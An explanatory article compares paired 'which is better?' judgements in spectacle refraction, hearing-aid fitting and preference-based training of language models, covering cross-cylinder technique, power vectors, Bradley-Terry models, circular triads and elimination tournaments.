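# What clinical "which is better?" fitting procedures reveal about eliciting reliable human preferences

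## Three procedures that ask people which of two things is better

In a paired comparison, a person considers two options and says which is better, or which has more of a named quality such as sharpness or comfort. Optometrists use paired comparisons to choose spectacle lenses, and audiologists use them to adjust hearing aids. AI developers use them to train and rank language models, the systems behind chatbots.

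Asking for comparisons is practical because hardly anyone could state the lens power they need, but most people can say which of two views looks sharper. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert gives much the same reason for the method's success in AI: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### The eye examination

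An optometrist working out a spectacle prescription needs up to three numbers for each eye. The sphere is lens power that acts equally in every direction; a minus sphere corrects short sight and a plus sphere corrects long sight. The cylinder is extra power that acts in only one direction. It corrects astigmatism, in which the eye focuses more strongly along one direction than another. The axis is the cylinder's orientation, given as an angle of up to 180 degrees.

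Lens power is measured in dioptres (D) and equals one divided by the focal length in metres. A +3.00 D lens brings light from a distant object to a focus 33 cm away. Prescriptions usually go in steps of 0.25 D, which is the power of a weak lens with a focal length of four metres.

*Subjective Refraction Instruction*, Wilkinson's training lecture from the University of Iowa, gives the example prescription −2.75 +1.00 × 078. The sphere is −2.75 D, and the cylinder adds 1.00 D at right angles to its axis, which is at 78 degrees. The lens therefore has a power of −2.75 D along the axis and −1.75 D at right angles to it. The average of the two, −2.25 D, is called the spherical equivalent and equals the sphere plus half the cylinder.

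The examiner usually starts with an estimate from an automatic instrument or from shining a light into the eye, neither of which requires the patient to answer questions. In the next part, which optometrists call subjective refraction, the patient looks at a letter chart through a bank of interchangeable lenses and compares views. According to Bowling's *Which is better*, the examiner usually asks "One or two?" when refining the cylinder and its axis. The examiner flips a small lens, the Jackson cross cylinder, which has a little plus power in one direction and the same amount of minus power at right angles to it. In the test for cylinder power, one side of the flip shows the letters with slightly more cylinder and the other with slightly less. Both views are a little blurred. The patient picks the clearer one, and the examiner changes the lens accordingly and asks again.

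Wilkinson accepts "no difference" as an answer, so his version is not a forced choice, in which the patient must pick one of the two options. This may not reassure patients. Review of Optometry's *Eeny Meeny Miny Moe* reports that many are convinced a single wrong answer will leave them with the wrong glasses, and they struggle most when the two views barely differ. Wilkinson tells trainees that the question has "no absolute right answer" and that results vary a little from day to day and from doctor to doctor. He advises them to hold the new lenses over the patient's old glasses before prescribing, to see whether the change makes any practical difference.

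### The hearing-aid fitting

Gain is how much a hearing aid amplifies sound at a given pitch, in decibels (dB). The scale is logarithmic, so 10 dB more means ten times the sound power. The usual kind of hearing loss takes away soft sounds while loud ones stay loud, so turning everything up equally does not work. The audiologist has to fit everyday sounds into a narrower range, with soft sounds audible, moderate ones comfortable and loud ones tolerable (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024, *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*).

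A hearing aid's first settings come from a prescription formula. The audiologist measures the softest tone the patient can hear at each of several pitches and plots the results on a chart called an audiogram, which the formula converts into a target gain for each band of pitch. The best-known formulas come from Australia's National Acoustic Laboratories, which released its latest in 2025. That formula is based on data from millions of earlier fittings and more than 10,000 ratings that wearers gave during real listening situations, according to National Acoustic Laboratories' *NAL-NL3*. The audiologist then uses a microphone in the ear canal to check whether the aid delivers the target gain. It often doesn't, because ear canals differ and fitting software makes errors. Guidelines allow a deviation of 5 dB either way, though Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments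 in Speech-Shaped Noises*, found no direct evidence from listeners to support that figure.

The patient has not yet been asked for an opinion. Formulas describe the average ear, but people with identical audiograms can want different things, so the clinician fine-tunes the hearing aids, often in a quiet room with live speech as the test sound. The clinician makes more adjustments after the patient has worn the aids for some days or weeks. *Real-life and real-time hearing aid experiences* describes how much this second round depends on memory and vocabulary, because the wearer has to remember and describe a difficult moment, and the clinician has to guess what the sound was and which control might help.

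This is looser than the optometrist's routine, and Tasnim and colleagues note that no standard method exists for these fine adjustments. Hearing-aid researchers have used the strict form, in which a listener hears two settings and picks one, for nearly half a century. More recently, phone apps have also let wearers use it to tune their own aids. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, a follow-up to Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer's experiment, cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning has little measured or perceived benefit, and suggests that patients may not hear most of the changes.

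### Preference-based training

A language model starts out as a system that continues text. Developers need several further rounds of training to make an assistant of it, and in preference-based training they adjust the model towards outputs that people prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the standard version in three stages:

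1. Annotators, the people who judge AI outputs, compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, and training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, which can now stand in for the annotators on answers that no person has read.

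In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, a worker chats with the model and then chooses between two possible replies on an eight-point scale. The scale has no midpoint, so the worker must favor one reply. The researchers then reduced each rating to a record of which reply won. Other interfaces allow a tie.

Whatever form the comparison takes, the answer is relative. The winning reply is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. The scores are also meaningful only relative to each other, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted choices. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy and not as an "absolute measurement device". Similarly, a patient's preference for view two does not show whether view two is any good, but the optometrist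 can check by asking the patient to read the chart.

The clinics and the AI companies also differ in whom they ask. A patient chooses a lens that they will wear themselves, while an annotator chooses on behalf of strangers, and the developer pools many annotators' choices into one model.

Public leaderboards let anyone vote on which of two answers is better. On Arena, the best known of them, visitors see answers from two unnamed models, vote, and only then learn which models they were. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into a ranking with a statistical model designed for paired comparisons. In the week to 22 November 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 held the top places with 1,527 and 1,520 points, a gap within the margin of error. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's report on the weekly table, cautions that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences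 and do not measure absolute ability.

### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Human comparisons were central to the recipe for training language models in 2022, but they no longer are. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from the three-step recipe of OpenAI's InstructGPT to the recipes of 2025 and 2026, which rely mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and the reward need not come from a person. For example, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution. Several of the 2026 recipes train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding and then merge them into one.

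Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer that a program can check. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two main sources of reward for these requests. A rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, and another AI model usually marks responses against them. Some studies report that models follow instructions better when trained with rubrics than with preference-based reward models, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that training with rubrics depends heavily on the quality of the judge. AI models can also make the paired comparisons in place of human annotators.

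People still make some of these comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. His RLHF Book probably gives the best description of the role that remains, which is to tune the style of language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is right, human comparisons now matter most for the qualities on which developers are least able to check them.

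### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

People may doubt a measurement's repeatability, reproducibility or validity. Suppose a father marks his daughter's height on a door frame, then does it again five minutes later. If the two marks coincide, his measurement is repeatable, meaning that the same examiner gets the same result when measuring the same person. If her mother then measures her and gets the same result, the measurement is also reproducible, meaning that different examiners agree. But if the girl kept her shoes on throughout, all three marks agree and are too high. The measurement is not valid, because it does not measure what the parents meant to measure, and repeating it with the shoes on would not reveal the mistake.

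This problem is well known in eye clinics. Wilkinson warns that patients often like extra minus power and may keep asking for more, even after it only makes the letters look smaller and darker without making them easier to read. His rule is to add minus power only if it helps the patient read further down the chart, by roughly one line for every 0.25 D. He describes a similar problem in the red-green test, where the patient compares black letters on red and green backgrounds. The answer should show whether light comes to a focus in front of the retina or behind it, but some patients just prefer red and choose it every time, so their answers are consistent but useless for setting the lens.

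Which hearing-aid setting people prefer can depend on what "better" means. Tasnim and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 people with hearing loss compared a manufacturer's prescription with an alternative that had less gain around 1 kHz, a pitch in the middle of the speech range. Across all the sounds, the listeners preferred the two settings equally. They favoured the manufacturer's setting when asked about understanding speech and the alternative when asked about comfort. They also preferred the manufacturer's setting for soft speech and the alternative for cafeteria noise. A wearer who reliably picks the comfortable setting may therefore be giving up some speech understanding. *Updated Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults* addresses this risk for severe and profound hearing loss. It allows clinicians to adjust an aid to the patient's judgement,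 but recommends that they preserve the audibility of speech and measure it again afterwards.

The word "helpful" causes the same difficulty in AI. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could give the same answers month after month, so repeating the questions would catch an annotator who answers at random but miss one who consistently uses a different meaning from the one the developer intended.

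An outside measurement can catch that. When the instruments indicate 1.00 D of cylinder but the patient has reached 2.00 D and wants more, Wilkinson concludes that the cross-cylinder test is not working for this patient and switches to another method. A developer who collects opinions on tone or tact has no such instrument to check them against.

Researchers can still learn much from the answers themselves, and the questions to investigate are the same for lenses, hearing aids and chatbots. How different must two options be before people can tell them apart, and how much more different before they care? Will the same person choose the same option tomorrow, or with a different examiner? Does the choice depend on which option came first, where the search started, or what the person expected to find? How many comparisons can someone make before the answers get worse? Once people go home with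 the option they chose, does it serve them better than the one they turned down?

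## How an eye examination turns answers into a lens prescription

The examiner starts with an instrument's estimate of the prescription and blurs the patient's view slightly. The examiner then finds the sphere power, adjusts the axis and power of the cylinder, balances the two eyes and lets the patient try the result. *Minus Cylinder Subjective Refraction Techniques for Clinicians* (Wilkinson, 2016) gives step sizes and stopping rules for each stage.

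### Finding the sphere

The first estimate comes from an autorefractor or a retinoscope. An autorefractor projects light onto the retina and calculates the eye's focusing error from the reflection. With a retinoscope, the examiner sweeps a streak of light across the pupil, watches how the reflection moves, and adds lenses until it stops moving. The examiner can also start from the patient's old prescription, but Wilkinson likes this option least because it gives no information about the eye's current state.

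The estimate is usually close. *Age-Related Clinical Agreement Between Noncycloplegic Autorefraction and Subjective Refraction* (Candan, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measurements in 827 eyes and found the spherical equivalents within 0.50 D of each other in 90.8% of them. This figure may slightly overstate the machine's accuracy, since the doctors used its reading as a reference and the study included only eyes that could reach normal vision.

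Autorefractors tend to err towards too much minus, because looking into an instrument prompts the eye to focus as if on something near. Focusing adds plus power to the eye, so a young patient can cancel surplus minus in a lens without noticing and still read the chart. Surplus plus blurs the chart because the eye has no way to remove it.

For this reason the examiner starts with too much plus power and works down. Wilkinson first adds +0.75 D, a step called fogging, which should make the patient lose two or three lines on the letter chart. If it doesn't, he adds another +0.75 D. He then reduces the plus in steps of 0.25 D until the patient reads the 20/20 or 20/15 line or stops improving. Under the end-point rule, "maximum plus to best visual acuity", the examiner chooses the lens with the most plus or the least minus among those that give the best acuity.

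Without the rule, the patient's preference for extra minus would lead to a lens that is too strong. Shapiro explains in *Clinical Procedures* that a little extra minus makes the eye focus, which narrows the pupil and reduces blur at the edges of the image, so the patient reports a sharper picture.

### The Jackson cross cylinder

The physicist George Stokes described the cross-cylinder lens in 1849. *The Jackson Cross-Cylinder. Part 1* (Harris, 2007) argues that Stokes deserves credit for the lens and the American ophthalmologist Edward Jackson for the routine. Jackson was using the lens in the 1880s to check the power of a cylinder. According to a colleague, ophthalmologists at the time thought it little better than a toy.

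The two opposite powers of a ±0.25 D cross cylinder average to zero and together act as a 0.50 D cylinder. Red dots mark the axis of its minus cylinder, and white dots mark the axis of its plus cylinder. The handle lies midway between the two axes, so flipping the lens swaps their positions.

Wilkinson's guide writes cylinders with minus power. The earlier example, −2.75 +1.00 × 078, becomes −1.75 −1.00 × 168 in this notation, which describes the same lens starting from its other main direction.

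Suppose an eye needs 1.50 D of cylinder and the lens in front of it has only 1.00 D. To test the power, the examiner lines up the dots on the cross cylinder with the cylinder's axis. With red on the axis, the cross cylinder supplies the missing 0.50 D and the letters become clear. With white on the axis, it takes away 0.50 D, leaving the eye 1.00 D short. Most patients will find the choice easy. The examiner then adds cylinder and flips the cross cylinder again.

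Once the lens has the correct 1.50 D of cylinder, one view has 0.50 D too much and the other 0.50 D too little. Both are equally blurred, so the patient says they look the same, and the examiner stops. The best setting is halfway between the two views and clearer than either, but the patient sees it only after the examiner swings the cross cylinder away.

To find the axis, the examiner turns the cross cylinder so that its dots lie 45 degrees either side of the correcting cylinder's axis. Each flip swings the combined axis to the other side. The examiner turns the correcting cylinder towards the red dot of the clearer view, and again stops when neither view is better.

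Throughout, the examiner keeps the spherical equivalent constant by adding +0.25 D of sphere for every −0.50 D of cylinder. An astigmatic eye focuses light into two separate lines, and the point of least blur between them must fall on the retina for the comparison to be fair. Perches, Collados and Ares (2016), in *Retinal Image Simulation of Subjective Refraction Techniques*, computed the images an eye would receive during the test. When the point of least blur was on the retina, it was easy to see which pair was equally blurred. When it was elsewhere and the chart showed letters, no cylinder produced an equal pair, so the result depended on who was judging. The simulated eye had only ordinary focusing errors. Real eyes have other optical defects as well, and for some of them no pair ever looks equally blurred.

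Wilkinson admits that "the decision gets harder as we get closer to our goal of equality". When a patient starts to hesitate, he adds "or do they look the same?", which is the answer he is working towards. If a patient insists on choosing, the test can still end when the patient asks for another 0.25 D and then wants it removed. He then keeps the smallest cylinder that gives the clearest vision.

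A stronger cross cylinder makes the two views blurrier. The clinicians writing in Review of Optometry find the ±0.50 D version quicker and more reliable than the ±0.25 D. They base this on clinical experience and cite no trial. Some optometrists expect the weaker version to give a finer result.

### A refraction from start to finish

Suppose a patient's right eye needs −2.00 −1.50 × 175. The examiner does not know this, and the autorefractor reads −2.50 −1.00 × 165. The table follows Wilkinson's rules with a ±0.25 D cross cylinder.

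| Step | What the patient reports | Lens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Autorefractor | Nothing | −2.50 −1.00 × 165 |
| Add +0.75 D | Loses two lines | −1.75 −1.00 × 165 |
| Remove plus in 0.25 D steps | Reads more down to −2.25; at −2.50 the letters only look darker | −2.25 −1.00 × 165 |
| Axis, first pair | Prefers the higher axis | −2.25 −1.00 × 180 |
| Axis, second pair | Prefers the lower axis | −2.25 −1.00 × 170 |
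| Axis, third pair | Prefers the higher axis | −2.25 −1.00 × 175 |
| Axis, fourth pair | "The same" | No change |
| Power, first pair | Prefers more cylinder | −2.00 −1.50 × 175 |
| Power, second pair | Prefers more cylinder (a mistake) | −1.75 −2.00 × 175 |
| Power, third pair | Prefers less | −1.75 −1.75 × 175 |
| Power, fourth pair | Prefers less | −1.75 −1.50 × 175 |
| Power, fifth pair | "The same" | No change |
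| Add +0.50 D, then remove plus in 0.25 D steps | Reads more down to −2.00; calls −2.25 "better" but reads no further | −2.00 −1.50 × 175 |

The examiner tests the axis first because the starting cylinder is at least 1.00 D. Wilkinson tests the power first when the cylinder is weaker, because instruments sometimes show a small cylinder that the eye doesn't need, and the examiner could keep turning its axis all the way round the dial.

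The axis moves by 15 degrees at first. Each time the patient's answer reverses the direction, the next step is smaller: 10 degrees, then 5, 3 and 1. If the cylinder is stronger than 2.00 D, the first step is only 5 degrees, because the same axis error leaves more cylinder uncorrected. Shapiro calculates that a 5-degree error leaves 0.35 D uncorrected with a 2.00 D cylinder and 0.70 D with a 4.00 D cylinder.

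The patient's mistake comes at the second power pair. The cylinder is already right and the two views are equally blurred, but the patient picks one, and the examiner adds 0.50 D that the eye doesn't need. The next pair is much easier because one view corrects the astigmatism fully and the other is 1.00 D out, so the patient reverses. After a reversal the examiner changes the cylinder by only 0.25 D at a time, and two of these steps remove the extra 0.50 D. The mistake adds three questions but doesn't change the final cylinder.

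Changing the cylinder also changes the sphere the patient needs. A 0.25 dioptre (D) change in cylinder calls for a 0.125 D change in sphere, which is smaller than the lenses allow, so Wilkinson leaves the sphere alone. After two of these changes, the sphere is 0.25 D out. He corrects this with a second sphere check, which he makes whenever the cylinder has changed by 0.50 D or the axis by 10 degrees.

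A mistaken "the same" is more dangerous. If the patient had said it at the first power pair, the examiner would have stopped with a third of the cylinder missing. No later flip would have exposed the error, so the examiner would have had to notice that the patient read fewer letters than expected.

After repeating these steps on the left eye, the examiner balances the two eyes, which makes sense only if both can see about equally well. Wilkinson blurs both eyes with +0.75 D, so that the patient's dominant eye does not take over, and covers them in turn while asking which sees more clearly. He adds +0.25 D to the clearer eye until they match or the dominant eye sees slightly more clearly. He then removes the blur from both eyes together, 0.25 D at a time, stopping when a further step doesn't help the patient read any more letters.

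One correction does not depend on the patient's answers. Many examination rooms are short, and a lens that is perfect for a chart ten feet away has about a third of a dioptre too little minus power for seeing the horizon. The patient could never discover this by comparing views from the chair. Wilkinson adds −0.25 D for a ten-foot room. Finally, he puts the lenses in a trial frame, an adjustable pair of test spectacles, and has the patient walk around the office.

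### Comparing two prescriptions

Subtracting sphere from sphere, cylinder from cylinder and axis from axis can give a badly wrong measure of how far two refractions differ, because the same lens can be written in two ways. For example, −2.75 +1.00 × 078 and −1.75 −1.00 × 168 describe the same lens, but subtraction gives differences of 1.00 D of sphere, 2.00 D of cylinder and 90 degrees of axis. Averaging can fail too. Axes 5 and 175 are only 10 degrees apart, but their mean is 90, which is nearly perpendicular to both.

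Researchers therefore convert each prescription into a power vector, a set of three numbers that are all in dioptres. With sphere *S*, cylinder *C* and axis *a*:

- M = S + C/2
- J0 = −(C/2) cos(2a)
- J45 = −(C/2) sin(2a)

M is the spherical equivalent. J0 is the part of the astigmatism along the horizontal and vertical, and J45 is the part along the diagonals. The angle is doubled because turning a cylinder by 180 degrees leaves its effect unchanged and turning it by 90 degrees reverses its astigmatic effect.

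The worked example began at −2.50 −1.00 × 165, which gives M = −3.00, J0 = 0.43 and J45 = −0.25. It ended at −2.00 −1.50 × 175, which gives M = −2.75, J0 = 0.74 and J45 = −0.13. The differences are 0.25, 0.31 and 0.12 D. Squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the distance between the two lenses, about 0.41 D.

A difference in axis matters more when the cylinder is stronger. In Candan and colleagues' study, the autorefractor's axis differed from the doctors' by more than 10 degrees in 27.2% of eyes. These were mostly eyes with a weak cylinder, averaging about half a dioptre, so few of the patients would have seen much difference.

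Power vectors also explain why the cross-cylinder test has two parts. In *Jackson cross cylinder*, Furlan, Muñoz-Escrivá and Kowalczyk (2000) draw astigmatism as an arrow on a plane with J0 and J45 as its two directions. Call the remaining error **e** and the cross cylinder **x**. The patient sees **e** + **x** on one side of the flip and **e** − **x** on the other, and prefers the view with the shorter arrow. The squared lengths differ by four times the length of **x** times the component of **e** along **x**, so the views look equal when that component is zero.

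When a patient sees no difference between the two views, the astigmatic error may still have a component at right angles to the arrow that represents the cross cylinder. For example, if an eye has astigmatism at 45 degrees and the examiner tests only at 90 and 180, both views are equally blurred. The patient would truthfully answer "no difference", and the test would miss the whole error. Turning the cross cylinder by 45 degrees turns its arrow by 90, which reveals the error. These two comparisons are enough to detect astigmatism in any direction.

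### When the examiner overrules the patient

Besides the patient's preferences, the examiner can use the letters the patient reads correctly and the instrument's measurement. In the worked example, the patient called −2.25 "better" but read no more letters with it, so the examiner went back to −2.00. When a patient always chooses red in the red-green test, Wilkinson returns to the power from the second letter check. If the patient ends up seeing worse than at the start or in their old glasses, he rechecks everything.

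The examiner can use the instrument's reading to overrule a patient who keeps asking for more cylinder, as in his earlier example. But the instrument can also be wrong, and the examiner can then choose between its lens and the patient's by testing how well the patient reads letters with each. Shapiro reports ten patients whom an optometrist refracted with the cross cylinder after an autorefractor reading. Six read letters better with the optometrist's lens, and four read equally well with both. The largest difference was in a very short-sighted patient. With the autorefractor's −11.50 −2.75 × 15, the patient could read at 6 metres only what a normal eye reads at 18 metres. With the optometrist's −9.25 −1.50 × 15, the patient could read what a normal eye reads at 7.5 metres.

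Reading letters is a coarse check, though. Another of the ten read the same line with −6.50 D of sphere as with −6.00 D, so the examiner had to choose between them by the rule of maximum plus. Patients can also improve their score by leaning forward. Wilkinson notes that they gain a whole line by leaning 16 inches closer in a ten-foot room, and asks them to sit back.

### Refraction run by software

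A routine with such definite rules is well suited to automation. Software chooses the next question and changes the lenses, while the patient still judges which view is better. *Clinical evaluation of an automated subjective refraction method* (Otero, Aldaba and Pujol, 2018) describes a version that needed no examiner to interpret the answers. It used an ordinary phoropter, the bank of lenses that optometrists use, fitted with motors, and a keyboard for the patient.

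Patients answered two kinds of question. In one, a letter E appeared three times, pointing in random directions, and the patient pressed the matching arrow. In the other, the patient saw the same letter through two different lenses for four seconds each, in random order, and picked the clearer view. The program listed candidate lenses around the starting point, ordered them by their power-vector distance from the one with the most minus power, and showed the patient the two lenses at the ends of the list. After each answer, it discarded half of the remaining lenses.

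Halving is fast, but a wrong answer early on rules out the right lens, whereas an examiner using a cross cylinder can always reverse a change made by mistake.

Otero and colleagues tested 50 healthy adults and reported limits of agreement, the range that should contain 95% of the differences between two methods. Compared with a clinician's refraction, the program had narrower limits than an autorefractor for the spherical equivalent (±0.56 D against ±0.77 D) but wider limits for J45 (±0.31 D against ±0.18 D). The program never changed the axis of the starting lens, which probably explains much of its worse result for J45. The researchers concluded that the program was not yet accurate enough to replace a clinician.

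*Evaluation of the Performance of Algorithm-Based Methods for Subjective Refraction* (Venkataraman, Sirak and colleagues, 2020) tested two commercial programs on 68 people aged 18 to 40. An examiner typed in each answer to the red-green and cross-cylinder tests, and the phoropter changed sphere and cylinder together in steps of 0.10 D. Only one program began by fogging the eye.

The standard examination took an average of 9.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 minutes for the program with fogging and 3.1 minutes for the one without it. Letter reading did not differ significantly. The average spherical equivalent was almost identical to the standard result with fogging, but 0.2 D more minus without it, an error that fogging is meant to prevent.

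Despite those averages, the two methods could give quite different results for an individual patient. The standard method's result could be anywhere from 0.8 D less short-sighted to 0.9 D more short-sighted than the fogging program's. Some of that spread must come from the standard method, since it was done on a different day and optometrists don't get exactly the same result each time either. The researchers still considered the differences clinically significant and suggested adding a final check of the sphere, which would use up some of the time saved.

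A newer program, SiviewExam, came closer to matching the human examiner it was compared with. Salah-Mabed, Péan and Gatinel (2026), in *Evaluation of a New Algorithm-Based Approach in Subjective Refraction*, tested it on 107 patients aged 19 to 69 in Paris. Two optometrists ran the program, which begins with an interview and then supplies questions that allow only specific answers. It uses more than 500 patient profiles to choose the next steps, and it flags answers that don't fit, which may mean that the patient has misunderstood, the equipment is faulty or the eye is diseased. A third optometrist, an expert, refracted the same patients by hand.

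The average difference in spherical equivalent was 0.01 D, with limits of agreement from −0.54 to +0.56 D. The limits were −0.34 to +0.25 D for J0 and −0.22 to +0.24 D for J45. All were within the 0.7 D that the researchers had set as acceptable. This is a good result, but both methods started from the same autorefractor reading, which would have helped them agree, and the study used only one expert. It excluded patients with eye disease, so it provides little evidence of how well the program's warnings work. The program's manufacturer funded the study, and some of the authors have a financial interest in the company. The researchers report no examination times and write that saving time is not the program's main aim.

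Its reports also show that the measured lens is not always the one to prescribe. For a long-sighted 26-year-old who had never worn glasses, the program measured about +4.00 D in each eye, but its report recommended building up to that power in stages because the patient would probably not tolerate the full power at once.

Another recent experiment suggests that an examiner still helps people avoid extra minus. In *Optometrist-guided versus self-driven subjective refraction using tunable optics* (Salvador-Roger, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026), 66 people adjusted a continuously variable lens, once with an optometrist in charge and once by themselves under supervision. The two spherical equivalents were less than 0.25 D apart in 73% of cases, and people read letters almost equally well with either result. People working alone set their astigmatism just as well, but they were a little more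 likely to keep the extra minus, so the optometrist's result tended to be slightly more plus where the two differed.

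## How paired comparisons are used to tune a hearing aid

An optometrist has to find at most three numbers for each eye, but Vyas, Brummet and colleagues (2021), in *Personalizing over-the-counter hearing aids using pairwise comparisons*, count 24 for a hearing aid: the sound level that should reach the eardrum at each of eight pitches, for soft, medium and loud input. No one could search through all the combinations by ear, so the researchers first reduced them to 15 ready-made settings. They took 934 audiograms representing Americans with mild to moderate hearing loss, worked out the standard prescription for each, sorted the prescriptions into 15 clusters and averaged each cluster. For 95% of these people, at least one of the 15 settings is within 5 dB of their prescription at every pitch for sounds of medium level.

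Wearers often prefer a setting other than the one closest to their prescription. Of the 35 people with hearing loss who compared the 15 settings, only 18 had a favourite within 5 dB of their prescription. Finding the others' favourites requires asking them, and the search methods differ mainly in how many questions they involve.

### Comparing every pair

In a round robin, the listener compares each setting with every other. With *n* settings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 15 Iowa settings make 105. Listeners often change their minds when they hear the same pair again, so the researchers presented each pair four times, for a total of 420 judgements per listener. Each time, the listener heard one sentence through both settings, could replay it, and had to choose one of the settings.

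The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of settings. Thirty settings form 435 pairs, and the 2,197 settings available in one commercial app form more than 2.4 million.

A round robin compares every pair of settings, but it may still not produce a clear winner. Only 8 of the 35 listeners had a setting that beat all 14 others. Vyas and colleagues therefore ranked the settings by their average share of wins, known as the Borda score. One listener's favourite won every comparison, while another's won only 70%, with three other settings within five percentage points of it. The researchers expect that such a listener would be happy with any of the four, so a search needs to find only one of them.

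### From choices to values

Researchers can also use the choices to estimate each setting's latent value, meaning its unobserved worth to the listener. The usual model is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vA − vB)))

Here vA and vB are the values of the two settings, and P is the probability that the listener picks A. If the values are equal, the listener picks each setting half the time. If A is worth 0.2 more than B, the model predicts that the listener will pick A 55% of the time. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

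The model can also predict the result of a comparison the listener hasn't made. Suppose a listener picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. A is then worth 1 more than B and 2 more than C, so the listener should pick A over C 88% of the time. If this prediction is reliable, the clinician has little need to have the listener compare A with C.

AI developers commonly train reward models with the same equation, but a neural network calculates each answer's score from its text. During training, the penalty for each human choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. If the model scores answer A one point above answer B, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B. In the second case, training raises B's score relative to A's.

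Tasnim and colleagues describe an experiment that applied this kind of training to hearing aids. The researchers trained a neural network on 210 pairs of sound files that people had compared. Its predictions then served as the reward for a program that learned how much to compress the range between soft and loud sounds. Five people with hearing loss tested the result and preferred it to the standard prescription.

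The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the options lie on a single scale from worse to better. A listener who judges one pair by clarity and the next by comfort is using two scales. The model also assumes that each option's value stays the same throughout the session. Franck, Dreschler and Lyzenga (2004), in *Methodological aspects of an adaptive multidirectional pattern search to optimize speech perception*, warn that a listener's idea of "better" can drift during an experiment. The model also treats errors as independent, meaning that a mistake on one question doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. A listener who stops paying attention for a minute will break this assumption. If a listener tends to choose whichever sound comes second, the model needs an extra term to account for it.

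### Circular triads

Suppose a listener prefers hearing aid setting A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits these answers, because A would have to score higher than itself. Statisticians call this a circular triad and use it to test whether a person's choices fit on a single scale.

One circular triad proves little, since the model allows for errors. If three settings are equally good, each answer is equally likely to go either way, and two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The model then predicts a circular result a quarter of the time, which is its maximum. If the settings are one point apart in value, the figure falls to 13%, and if they are three points apart, to less than 1%.

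There are 455 ways to choose three settings out of 15, and a listener who answered at random would make about a quarter of these triads, or 114, circular in one round robin. The number of circular triads can be calculated from how many comparisons each setting wins. In every triad that isn't circular, one setting beats the other two. A setting with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triads, so subtracting the sum of these numbers for all the settings from 455 gives the number of circular triads.

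Repeating the questions helps to separate errors from a real conflict. Under the model, the chance that a listener gives the same circular answers for any one triad on all four repetitions is at most 1 in 2,048. A listener who does so is more likely to be judging each pair by a different quality, for instance picking A over B for clearer speech, B over C for comfort, and C over A because it is louder.

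Vyas and colleagues checked the Iowa answers against related conditions that all follow from the Bradley-Terry model. For example, a setting with a higher Borda score should win its direct comparison with a lower-scoring one. If A ranks above B and B above C, the listener should prefer A to C at least as strongly as A to B or B to C. Depending on the listener and the condition, the answers met these conditions between 65% and 96% of the time. The researchers concluded that a search for the best setting should not rely on these conditions.

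That caution is sensible, but four repetitions are too few to show that the model is wrong. A listener who fits the model perfectly and picks A over B 73% of the time will still pick each setting twice in four comparisons about 23% of the time, and will favour B about 6% of the time. The first condition would therefore fail in 29% of such pairs even though the model is correct.

Pooling answers from several people can produce circular preferences even if each person is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fits these pooled answers best by giving all three replies the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, when the real split is two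 to one. This problem matters more for AI than for hearing aids, because an audiologist can fit a separate scale to each patient, while a developer usually fits one scale to everybody.

### Elimination tournaments

An elimination tournament reduces the number of comparisons by dropping settings that lose. In a single-elimination tournament, each comparison removes one setting, so 15 settings need only 14 comparisons.

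One mistake can remove the best option, as in the refraction program that halves its list of lenses after each answer. Suppose a listener picks the best of 16 settings 73% of the time, whatever the alternative. That setting must win four rounds in a row, which it will do only 29% of the time. If the listener hears each pair up to three times and the majority decides, the chance rises to 46%, but the procedure can take up to 45 comparisons.

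A double-elimination tournament drops a setting only after its second defeat, so it needs roughly twice as many comparisons as single elimination. *How many settings does an OTC hearing aid need?* (Jorgensen, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) shows an example with 16 settings and 30 comparisons. One setting lost in the third round, won its next three comparisons and reached the final, where it lost to the same setting again. A single-elimination tournament would have found the same winner but dropped the runner-up in the third round.

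Jorgensen and colleagues studied how many settings a hearing aid should offer if people buy it over the counter and set it up themselves. Their 35 listeners preferred a collection of 32 settings to one of 16, 16 to 4, and 4 to the standard prescription. Speech tests did not pick up these differences. They caution that people who prefer one setting might still accept another, so the ranking alone doesn't show that anyone needs 32.

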